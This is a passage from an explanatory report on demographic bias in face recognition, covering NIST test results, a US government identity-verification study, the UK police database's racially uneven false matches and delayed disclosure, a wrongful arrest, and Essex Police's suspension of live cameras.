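If the developer then reduces group A's rate to 0.1 and changes nothing else, nobody is worse off, but the worst-to-best ratio jumps from 8 to 80. The ratio to the geometric mean rises less, from 4 to about 7, because it depends less on a single very low rate. If all four original rates rose tenfold, everyone would be worse off and neither ratio would change. A buyer therefore needs the rates as well as the ratios. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that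 also found no single measure of fairness reliable.

Real gaps can be far larger than in this example. One algorithm in NIST's guide wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Both rates are higher than the overall rate of 1 in 33,000, presumably because that figure includes pairs of people who look less alike.

### Why better photographs fix only one kind of error

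A false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person look too different. Bad photography is a common cause, and it can affect some groups more than others. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, strong lighting can overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

The 2019 results fit this explanation. Police take US mugshots with a standard set-up designed to work for all races, and Black and white people had the lowest false negative rates in those photos. Border officers have little time and less control over conditions, and people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates in border photos. Better cameras and lighting should therefore narrow this gap.

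Better photographs will not do much about false positives, because an algorithm that has not learned to tell the faces in some group apart will confuse them even in perfect portraits. NIST now attributes the gaps in false positives to developers who have not trained their algorithms on diverse data or to equalise false positive rates. In 2019, Grother called training data only a possible connection.

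The developer can retrain the algorithm, but a deployer can only choose another one or raise the threshold. NIST advises deployers to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive identification rate. This protects that group but increases missed matches in every group.

### The latest results

Face recognition has become much more accurate, but racial gaps remain. In 2018 NIST found that 0.2% of searches failed to return a person who was in the database, down from 4% in 2014. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the order of the leading developers changed in the September 2026 one-to-one results, but the gaps between groups persisted.

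NIST's December 2025 guide describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but says they still produce more false positives on African and Asian faces, with some exceptions. In the search test, one algorithm's false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a mistake. A simple adjustment for database size reduces the ratio to about 60. The guide also points to another algorithm whose rates were at most three times its rate for Eastern European women.

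New companies can still do well. The little-known American developer TrueSight Laboratories rose to the top ranks of the search test in September, according to Singal's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (2026). In October, NIST began requiring newcomers to the search test to reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one matching first, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

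A company that can advertise a small gap has a commercial reason to reduce it. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier to governments, announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's search scenarios, including one with a database of 12 million people, and was in the "Top Tier in Fairness" for false positives. However, some companies have advertised bias-free products without evidence.

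### Do tiny error rates matter?

The industry's main reply to the 2019 study was that ratios exaggerate the problem. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, a US trade group, discusses an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men. These rates were 10 and 2.5 times the rate for white men, but the algorithm was still right about at least 999 of every 1,000 pairs of strangers. Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any racial group or either sex. Search algorithms from six suppliers, including suppliers to the FBI and US border authorities, had no detectable gap in false positives.

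The association also questioned some of NIST's data. One of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched about 1% of pairs of Somalis but only 0.07% of pairs of Ethiopians, although the two countries' populations are closely related. Mislabelled records or differences in photography may have inflated the Somali rate. This possibility is a good reason to distrust the most extreme ratios, but it cannot account for a gap that also appeared in other countries and in US mugshots.

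In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, Baker (2022) argued that recent improvements had shown the disparities were largely due to a couple of technical issues. Biometric Update complained in *Facial recognition NIST fake news or old views* that people in policy debates still cite the 2019 report as evidence of alarming bias in modern algorithms.

The association is right that a ten-to-one gap between two negligible rates may not matter, and that a ratio does not show how many people an algorithm will harm. But the error rate for a single comparison does not show that either, because a search makes many comparisons. The association points out that many databases are small, such as the 250 passengers on a flight. At its own example rates, the formula above gives a false match in about 2.5% of searches for a white man and 22% for a Black woman, if all 250 people are of the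 same race and sex as the person being searched for. A deployer would use a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower both rates but not necessarily close the gap.

The harm also depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list being searched. Nearly everyone who boards a flight is on the passenger list, so few searches can produce this kind of false positive. At a football stadium, the system may check tens of thousands of people in a day against a police watchlist, and almost none of them are on it. If the system has a higher false positive rate for Black people, innocent Black people will be more likely to be stopped.

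In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) make a broader case against relying on laboratory results. Street cameras record blurred, badly lit and partly covered faces, while most of NIST's photographs are much clearer. Some systems search hundreds of millions of faces, far more than the 12 million in NIST's largest mugshot test. They also argue that the people in test sets often differ from the people deployers use the systems on.

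NIST accepts that it does not have every kind of bad photograph but replies that racial gaps in false positives appear even in good ones. Poor images raise false negative rates, but they may widen or narrow the gaps in false positives, depending on the algorithm. A police force therefore cannot work out its own false positive rates from NIST's figures and would have to test the system on its own images.

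The best algorithms also do little for someone whose face the police search with an old one. When error rates fell sharply in 2018, Grother pointed out that users would have to update their technology to benefit. Many are slow to update, and British police searched their national database with an outdated algorithm.

When police investigate a past crime, they often set no threshold and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50. If the suspect is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever the suspect's race. Grother and colleagues call gaps in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" in this case, and the association quotes them. But the outcome then depends on how well officers compare faces, and the researchers cite evidence that people often do this badly.

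The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. The association's statement that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without a known mistaken arrest is therefore out of date. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, although police had no corroborating evidence. The nine cases show that human review does not reliably catch the software's errors, but they cannot show how much the algorithms' racial gaps contributed, because bad photographs and careless police work also played a part. The federation notes that the software is often better than people at comparing faces, so a reviewer may be unable to correct it in the hardest cases.

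### What the laboratory test leaves out

NIST tests prototype algorithms, not finished products with their cameras and user instructions. Its current tables also group people by region of birth, so they do not give a separate rate for African Americans or Black Britons.

Because the test is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. Amazon did not submit an algorithm to the 2019 study, although police were already using its Rekognition software. A missing result leaves buyers without an independent error rate, but it does not prove that the product is biased.

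Gerchick and Cagle (2024), writing for the ACLU in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing*, say that companies and legislators use misleading test scores to justify wider use of facial recognition. NIST advises deployers to test the system they actually use, for example by running a large batch of searches offline on their own images.

### A government test with real users

The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US federal agencies, tested complete products. According to Biometric Update's *GSA finds 'bias' in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*, the agency had found that major commercial face-matching systems wrongly rejected Black users unusually often, and it declined to use the technology until this was resolved. It then recruited people across the country to try remote identity checks, in which users photograph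 an identity card and then their own face. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the test on their own phones, using five commercial products in random order. They reported their own race, age, gender and skin tone. All of them were who they claimed to be, so every rejection was a false negative. A product could reject someone because of the face comparison, the photograph, the identity card or the check that the user was a live person.

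For each product, the researchers calculated how far a group's rejection rate might differ from the average by chance, allowing for the number of groups they were comparing. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside that range. These are the results for four of the products, under the code names that the study gave them:

| Product | Average rejection rate | Range treated as equitable | Groups outside the range |
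|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin (more rejections) |

The fifth product, Hedgehog, rejected 53.1% of users. Even the best product turned away about one genuine user in ten, whereas the Federation of American Scientists puts the errors in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. The two figures measure different things, because NIST tests only the comparison of faces, while a person applying for a government benefit online has to get through the whole process. Good results for the algorithm alone are weak evidence that the whole process works well. Three of the five products used algorithms that NIST had tested.

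The ranges are wide, so "equitable" is a weak result. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, about one and a half times its average rate, and still passed. The study also included no impostors, so it did not measure false positives, the errors for which NIST had found the largest racial gaps.

Jay Meier of the biometrics company FaceTec objected to GSA's choice of products, according to Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. He argued that GSA had tested service companies that typically buy their face-matching software from others, which makes it hard to know whose technology failed. This limits the test's usefulness to anyone who wants to repair an algorithm, but matters less to an agency that has to buy a complete service.

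Unlike NIST, GSA did not publish the results under the companies' names. Biometric Update narrowed the five products to six possible companies, but a buyer still could not tell which of them had rejected Black users more often. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024), a spokesperson said that GSA's own login service, Login.gov, had chosen a vendor whose algorithm did well in NIST's test, and that it would consider the final results of GSA's study when they were ready.

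## A known bias kept from the public: the UK Police National Database

NIST advises police forces to test the system they use. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned such a test of the face search in the Police National Database, an intelligence system that British forces share. The test found that the software wrongly matched Black and Asian people far more often than white people. Police chiefs learned of this in September 2024 and raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, but lowered it again the next month because the search was producing fewer leads. The public heard about the bias in December 2025.

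### How the police search works

The database opened in 2011 and has included face search since 2013. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, it holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month. The German company Cognitec makes the software, FaceVACS-DBScan.

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with the custody photographs and returns the most similar ones that score above the threshold. A trained operator reviews them and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to compare the faces again and find other evidence before acting. Live cameras, which scan people in the street, are a separate system.

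### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers had stated their own ethnicity, sex and age, and included 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 white people. There were about ten pictures of each person, including police-style portraits, smartphone photos and selfies.

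The laboratory mixed the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women, and Asian, Black and white men). The groups were equal in size, so no group had more false matches simply because the database held more of its members.

It then ran two sets of searches. In one set of 3,513 searches, the volunteer's portrait was in the database, so the software should have found it. In the other set of 3,914, the portrait was not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

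With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the first 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the right person isn't in the database. The table gives the results at five thresholds. The first row is the share of searches that found the right person, and the other rows are false positive identification rates.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
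|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
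| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, a ratio of about 100. That ratio is imprecise, because the white women's rate amounts to about one false match in some 800 searches. But the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

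As in Gender Shades, the average for Black people combined very different rates for women and men. Asian men had a rate of 5.3% at this threshold and Asian women 3.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lowered the rate of correct identifications by only 1.6 percentage points. Searches for Black women still produced false positives 1.2% of the time (about seven in nearly 600 searches). Among the other five combinations of ethnicity and sex, only Asian men had a rate above zero, at 0.4%. The laboratory judged the remaining differences too small to be statistically significant, but the test included only 60 Black women, too few to settle the question.

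Finding no errors at 0.9 does not mean the true error rate is zero. A common rule of thumb is that if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 600 searches that is 0.5%, but the limit should be higher here because the searches used repeated pictures of the same 60 women and so were not independent.

The strictest threshold, 0.9, also created a different inequality. The software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. The rate was lowest for Black men, at 83.0%. A missed match mainly harms the victim of the crime, or the family if police are trying to identify a missing or dead person. A false positive can lead police to the home of an innocent person.

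### Who is at risk from a false match

A false match endangers someone whose photograph is already in the database, not the person in the officer's picture. The database includes some people whom police arrested but never charged. Most false matches share the ethnicity and sex of the person police are looking for, so the risk to each group depends partly on whom police search for.

For searches in which the right person was not in the database, the laboratory estimated who would come top of the list if the pictures police submitted had the same demographic mix as arrests in England and Wales. The shares of arrests below are calculated from the figures it used.

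| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches, no threshold | Share of top false matches, threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

A threshold makes the list of false matches much shorter but less balanced. It lowers the risk for everyone, but most for white men. At 0.7, only 13% of these searches return anyone. The chance that a search puts a white man at the top falls about twelvefold, from 47% to about 4%. For Black women, it falls only three- or fourfold, from 4% to just over 1%.

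These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the police database almost certainly does not have. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database. If Black women make up 1% of its 19 million pictures, the same as their share of arrests, the police hold about 190,000 pictures of them, six times as many as the laboratory used. Unless the software adjusts for the size of the database, false positive rates are probably higher in real searches than in the test.

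### The threshold goes up and comes down

Most of the chronology comes from two sources. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Sarah Jones, covers the ministry's side. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, covers the police side and draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

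- **March 2024:** The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office.
- **September 2024:** Police chiefs learned of the bias, and their council ordered a higher threshold.
- **October 2024:** The council reversed the order after forces complained. Home Office ministers heard about the bias for the first time.
- **April 2025:** The laboratory delivered its final report, which it updated for publication in October.
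- **4 December 2025:** The Home Office published the report.

Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office had already tested the software in 2022, a year after an upgrade, and found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups.

The forces complained because the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council accepted in its documents that the change had greatly reduced the bias, but recorded that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

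It is hard to tell from these figures how many useful leads the police lost, because a possible match may be the right person or a stranger. Even the strictest threshold in the laboratory's table lost only about 8% of correct identifications. If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's, most of the matches that disappeared would have been false. But a blurred security camera image can score low even against a photograph of the same person, so the police may have lost many genuine leads. They could have found out by rerunning searches from solved cases and counting the correct matches at each threshold.

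Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He doubted that it would survive legal scrutiny.

### What the Home Office published, and whom it told

When the report came out, the Home Office summarised the bias in one sentence, saying that at the police's operational setting the software was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It gave a success rate of over 99% at that setting but no false positive rate. Neither the Home Office nor the police chiefs would tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

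In the laboratory's table, correct identifications reach 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else. If the success rate comes from this test, the police were probably using a threshold at which the racial gap was large.

Publication drew complaints from officials who oversee the police or their use of data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Hanson (2025) replied in *Biometrics*, another ministerial answer, that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. Both accounts can be true, since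 a briefing in late November came before publication but some 20 months after the first findings.

Elected police and crime commissioners, who hold local forces to account, were blunter. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards and that nobody had told the communities affected. They acknowledged that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but thought this was "more by luck than design". The campaign group Liberty (2025) found it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

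### The case for keeping the search running

The Home Office and the police argued that the search helps catch dangerous offenders and that people, not software, decide whom to arrest. A trained operator and an investigator check every match, and the police treat it as intelligence rather than evidence. The Home Office said these safeguards were in place before the test. Afterwards, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office ordered an inspection and bought a new algorithm. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

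A loose threshold is easier to defend if the checks work, because an extra face on the list then takes an operator some time to check, while a missing one could leave a rape or murder unsolved. In a second answer also titled *Police*, Jones (2026) explained that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office gives no guidance on it. The police therefore decide how much risk of a false match other people should bear in return for the leads they want. The commissioners responded that the police cannot be left to assess their own work.

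In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not always check matches properly. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage, describes investigators who did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some had not looked for enough supporting evidence before acting, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. Users had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

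The ministry's main defence is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. Many officers may follow the rules, but the safeguard has to work every time a false match reaches an investigator. The lack of reported wrongful arrests also offers little reassurance. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that police do not log their use of the search, so a person may become a suspect without learning why.

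### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

On 8 January 2026, five weeks after the report came out, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the national search had matched him with a man on security footage. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man was clean-shaven, looked about ten years younger and resembled him only in his curly hair. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours.

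His photograph was in the database because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, when he was a student, after somebody attacked him on a night out. They released him without further action. He now has a second custody photograph and fears that it will lead to more false matches.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". In its public statement, it attributed the decision to arrest him to the officers' own visual assessment and denied racial profiling. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, an account from his barrister's chambers, Doughty Street.

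The case is good evidence that a human check can fail. A search through 19 million photographs is designed to find people who look alike, so an officer who sees a resemblance in the result learns little new. An alibi is independent evidence, and the police could have checked his alibi before they detained him.

Choudhury's case is much weaker evidence that racial bias in the algorithm caused the arrest, because one mistake cannot show a difference in error rates between groups. The laboratory's results make bias a plausible contributor, since the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men. The higher threshold of September 2024 might have prevented the arrest, depending on his photograph's score, but neither the journalists nor his barrister's chambers report that score.

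### Old software and its replacement

The laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which was released in 2020. By the time the results came out, the company was selling version 5.9. A Cognitec spokesperson told Biometric Update that several upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, and that the company had completely replaced the part of the software that finds faces (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

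NIST's results partly support Cognitec's claim that the old version was to blame, though a supplier has an interest in making that claim. Cognitec's algorithms did worst on West African women aged 65 and over, whose false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024. That is still one false match in every 200 comparisons. NIST's figures also don't establish how version 5.9 would perform on the laboratory's test, so upgrading might have narrowed the gap without closing it. An upgrade would still have been worth testing as a stopgap while the police waited for a replacement.

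Other police forces have used old versions even longer. Biometric Update reports that police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it, and stopped using it only in 2025. The outlet suggests that suppliers or regulators should insist on time limits in contracts.

The Home Office chose to switch to an algorithm from a new supplier, Idemia, which advertised its high rankings in NIST's tests. The ministry has committed £26 million to a national system that will use the new algorithm. It was due to come into operation in 2026. In November the ministry said forces could begin to adopt it "from next year", so the old software still seems to be in service more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias.

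The ministry now describes the replacement as "without bias", which goes further than the test results. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's Idemia test says the algorithm is highly accurate and has no significant demographic variation at some settings. Cognitec's old software also had settings with no significant gap in false positives, but the police chose not to keep the software at such a setting. The new system's fairness will depend on which threshold the police choose and whether they keep it when forces ask for more leads.

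### The proposals of November 2026

The Home Office opened a public consultation on police use of facial recognition on the day it published the laboratory's report. In *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO asked for clear rules on independent testing and pointed out that data protection law already requires police to take appropriate steps to identify and eliminate bias.

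On 4 November 2026, the government announced plans to require rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race in any facial recognition technology that the police use (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A new watchdog will advise on standards and monitor the police, and in extreme cases it could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. The government will also write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

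William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, how national technical standards would emerge, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and staff.

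The announcement does not mention publishing test results. Webster had said in December 2025 that meaningful oversight requires the timely publication of research. The Cognitec test was already independent and found the bias, but the Home Office kept the final report for almost eight months before the public could read it. A duty to test would not have prevented that delay. Parliament could add a duty to publish through the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced by mid-November.

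## Suspending a system to test it: live cameras in Essex

Essex Police, in England, stopped using live face recognition in August 2025, a year after introducing it. A study had found that the cameras recognised Black people on the force's watchlist more reliably than other people on it. The suspension lasted more than seven months, while the force compared the study with a laboratory test, asked the supplier for changes and took advice. It then resumed using the system with the same match threshold as before.

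Live cameras compare everyone who walks past a police van with a watchlist of people the police are looking for, such as suspects and missing children. If a face scores above the threshold for a match, the system alerts an operator, and officers decide whether to stop the person. The Israeli company Corsight makes the recognition software that Essex uses. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, reports in *Equality impact assessment* (2026) that the cameras had scanned about 2.6 million faces by the time of the pause, with 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests.

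### What the force knew when it bought the system

British police cannot rely on a supplier to check its software for bias. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its live facial recognition cameras, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used them unlawfully. One reason was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their practices affect different groups. The court did not find that the software was biased by race or sex, but the force had never checked, either itself or through independent testing. The supplier would not reveal its training data, but the court held that commercial secrecy did not release the police from their duty.

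Essex asked Corsight for evidence of independent testing, and the company supplied two sets of American results from 2022. Jennings reports that in NIST's test, the false match rate was 0.11% for Black women and 0.05% for white women, with men in between. He calls the difference of 0.06 percentage points the smallest gap of any algorithm tested. The difference alone doesn't show that the rate for Black women was more than twice the rate for white women. In the second test, run by the Department of Homeland Security, the software identified 99.8% of people.

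Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST had no information to support the figures Corsight had cited. Essex Police had said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. That number came from a test of software made by a different company, NEC, and NEC's software may use a different scale.

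Essex Police ran its own two-day trial in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and recorded no false alerts. This was more than South Wales Police had done. But when Essex began scanning the public, it had no reliable error rates by group for this system on British streets. It commissioned two studies to measure them, and both tests took place while the cameras were in use.

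### The Cambridge field study

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. The researchers knew which actors were on the watchlist, so they could count the ones the system missed, which is impossible in ordinary use. Wilding and Booth describe the results in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

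At the force's threshold of 55, on a scale of 1 to 100, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others. According to Jennings, if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, the system would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people.

False alerts were very rare. Jennings's summary reports no disparity in them, but Wilding and Booth found a passage in the study saying that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six cases are too few to measure a gap or to rule one out.

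### Can a correct match be unfair?

One could argue that better detection harms nobody, because the police have a reason to look for everyone on the watchlist and a suspect has no right to be overlooked. A false alert, however, can lead an officer to stop an innocent person. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) calls false identification "the central national concern" about the technology and stresses that it is rare.

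Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this "warrants further investigation".

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people are wanted for the same offences, and the cameras identify 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people. The Black suspects are then 20% more likely to face arrest for the same conduct. If officers on foot spotted 60 suspects from each group but ignored 10 of the white ones because of their race, few people would call it harmless. The gap can also hurt white people, because the system is less likely to find a missing white child than a missing Black child.

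Defenders of better detection are right that a correct match does not wrong the person matched. Recognising fewer Black suspects to close the gap would make little sense, and the fair remedy is to recognise more of the suspects in the other groups.

The effect on each community also depends on whom the police look for and where. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that the choice of locations can burden some communities more even if the software is unbiased. Essex does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, because it sees no policing need for the data. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urges all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias that comes from the watchlist.

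### The laboratory test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same 401 volunteers as the test of the custody photo search. The volunteers had walked past police cameras about ten times each in summer 2022, on four days in London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' portraits added and once without.

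| | Correct identifications, threshold 55 | Correct identifications, threshold 40 | False alerts, threshold 55 | False alerts, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2% | 95.3% | 0.00% | 4.34% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 96.0% | 0.22% | 2.00% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 96.4% | 0.83% | 10.24% |
| Black men | 94.3% | 98.6% | 0.20% | 3.14% |
| White women | 88.8% | 94.2% | 0.00% | 0.24% |
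| White men | 86.5% | 94.1% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Everyone | 89.3% | 95.4% | 0.17% | 2.93% |

The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equity in false alerts, because the test produced only seven at that threshold, involving just three volunteers. At thresholds of 50 and below, where there were more false alerts, the differences were significant and Black women had the highest rate. The same gap probably exists at 55, but the test was too small to detect it.

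The gap matters less with a short watchlist. Essex's lists average about 2,000 people, one-ninetieth the size of the laboratory's, which should make false alerts about 90 times rarer. For Black women at a threshold of 55, that would be roughly one false alert in 11,000 passes.

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 narrows the gap in correct identifications between Black men and white men from 7.8 to 4.5 percentage points, but it worsens the inequality in false alerts, with the rate for Black women rising twelvefold.

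The Cambridge researchers thought Essex could safely lower its threshold. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised staying between 50 and 55. He calculated from the laboratory's results that a threshold of 51 would raise the rate of correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and the rate of false alerts by 0.23 points. He thought this change might not be worthwhile. If Essex's own figures up to the pause had changed in proportion, the force would have gained about seven correct alerts and five false ones.

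### Why the two studies disagreed

The two studies agree more than the force suggested when it said that one found potential bias and the other did not. According to Essex Police, both found the software best at recognising Black men. The gap the laboratory measured between Black men and white men has a *z* of about 3, calculated from its published standard errors. Those were the highest and lowest of six groups, and the largest of 15 pairwise gaps can look significant by chance, but this one remains just about significant after a strict correction for that.

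Location explains some of the difference. The software recognised 93% of volunteers at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July but 84% in Oxford Street on 7 July, and more of the Black volunteers attended on 28 July.

The studies may also have counted people differently. With about 47 Black participants in Cambridge's sample, a ten-point gap gives a *z* of only about 1.2 if each person counts once, so the significant result presumably depended on counting repeated walks by the same actors separately. The laboratory averaged each volunteer's walks before comparing groups, which is more cautious because repeated walks by one person are not independent.

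Harder conditions can make the same bias look larger. Suppose scores for genuine matches follow a bell curve, and Black people's scores are on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white people's. If conditions are so poor that the system recognises 50% of white people, it will recognise 60% of Black people. If conditions improve until it recognises 89% of white people, it will recognise 93% of Black people. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, although the difference in scores has not changed.

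Conditions were easier in the laboratory's test. The 2022 filming days were bright and sunny, the volunteers' watchlist portraits were taken the same day, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones. The Cambridge team tested Essex's own cameras in winter. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), which used computer-generated faces, found that the extra errors from poor images fell mainly on marginalised groups, so it does not explain why Essex's cameras recognised Black people more often.

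A difference in software may also have contributed. The laboratory tested version Apollo 4, but published accounts of the Cambridge study do not specify a version.

The force took the conflicting results to an independent ethics committee in November 2025. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the committee advised the force to use both studies and ask the two teams to work out together why their results differed. Essex Police says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but it does not seem to have published a joint explanation.

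### What the suspension achieved

The suspension kept Essex Police from acting on the system's alerts while they worked out what the test results meant. Neither test required a suspension, since actors can walk past working cameras and a laboratory can replay old video.

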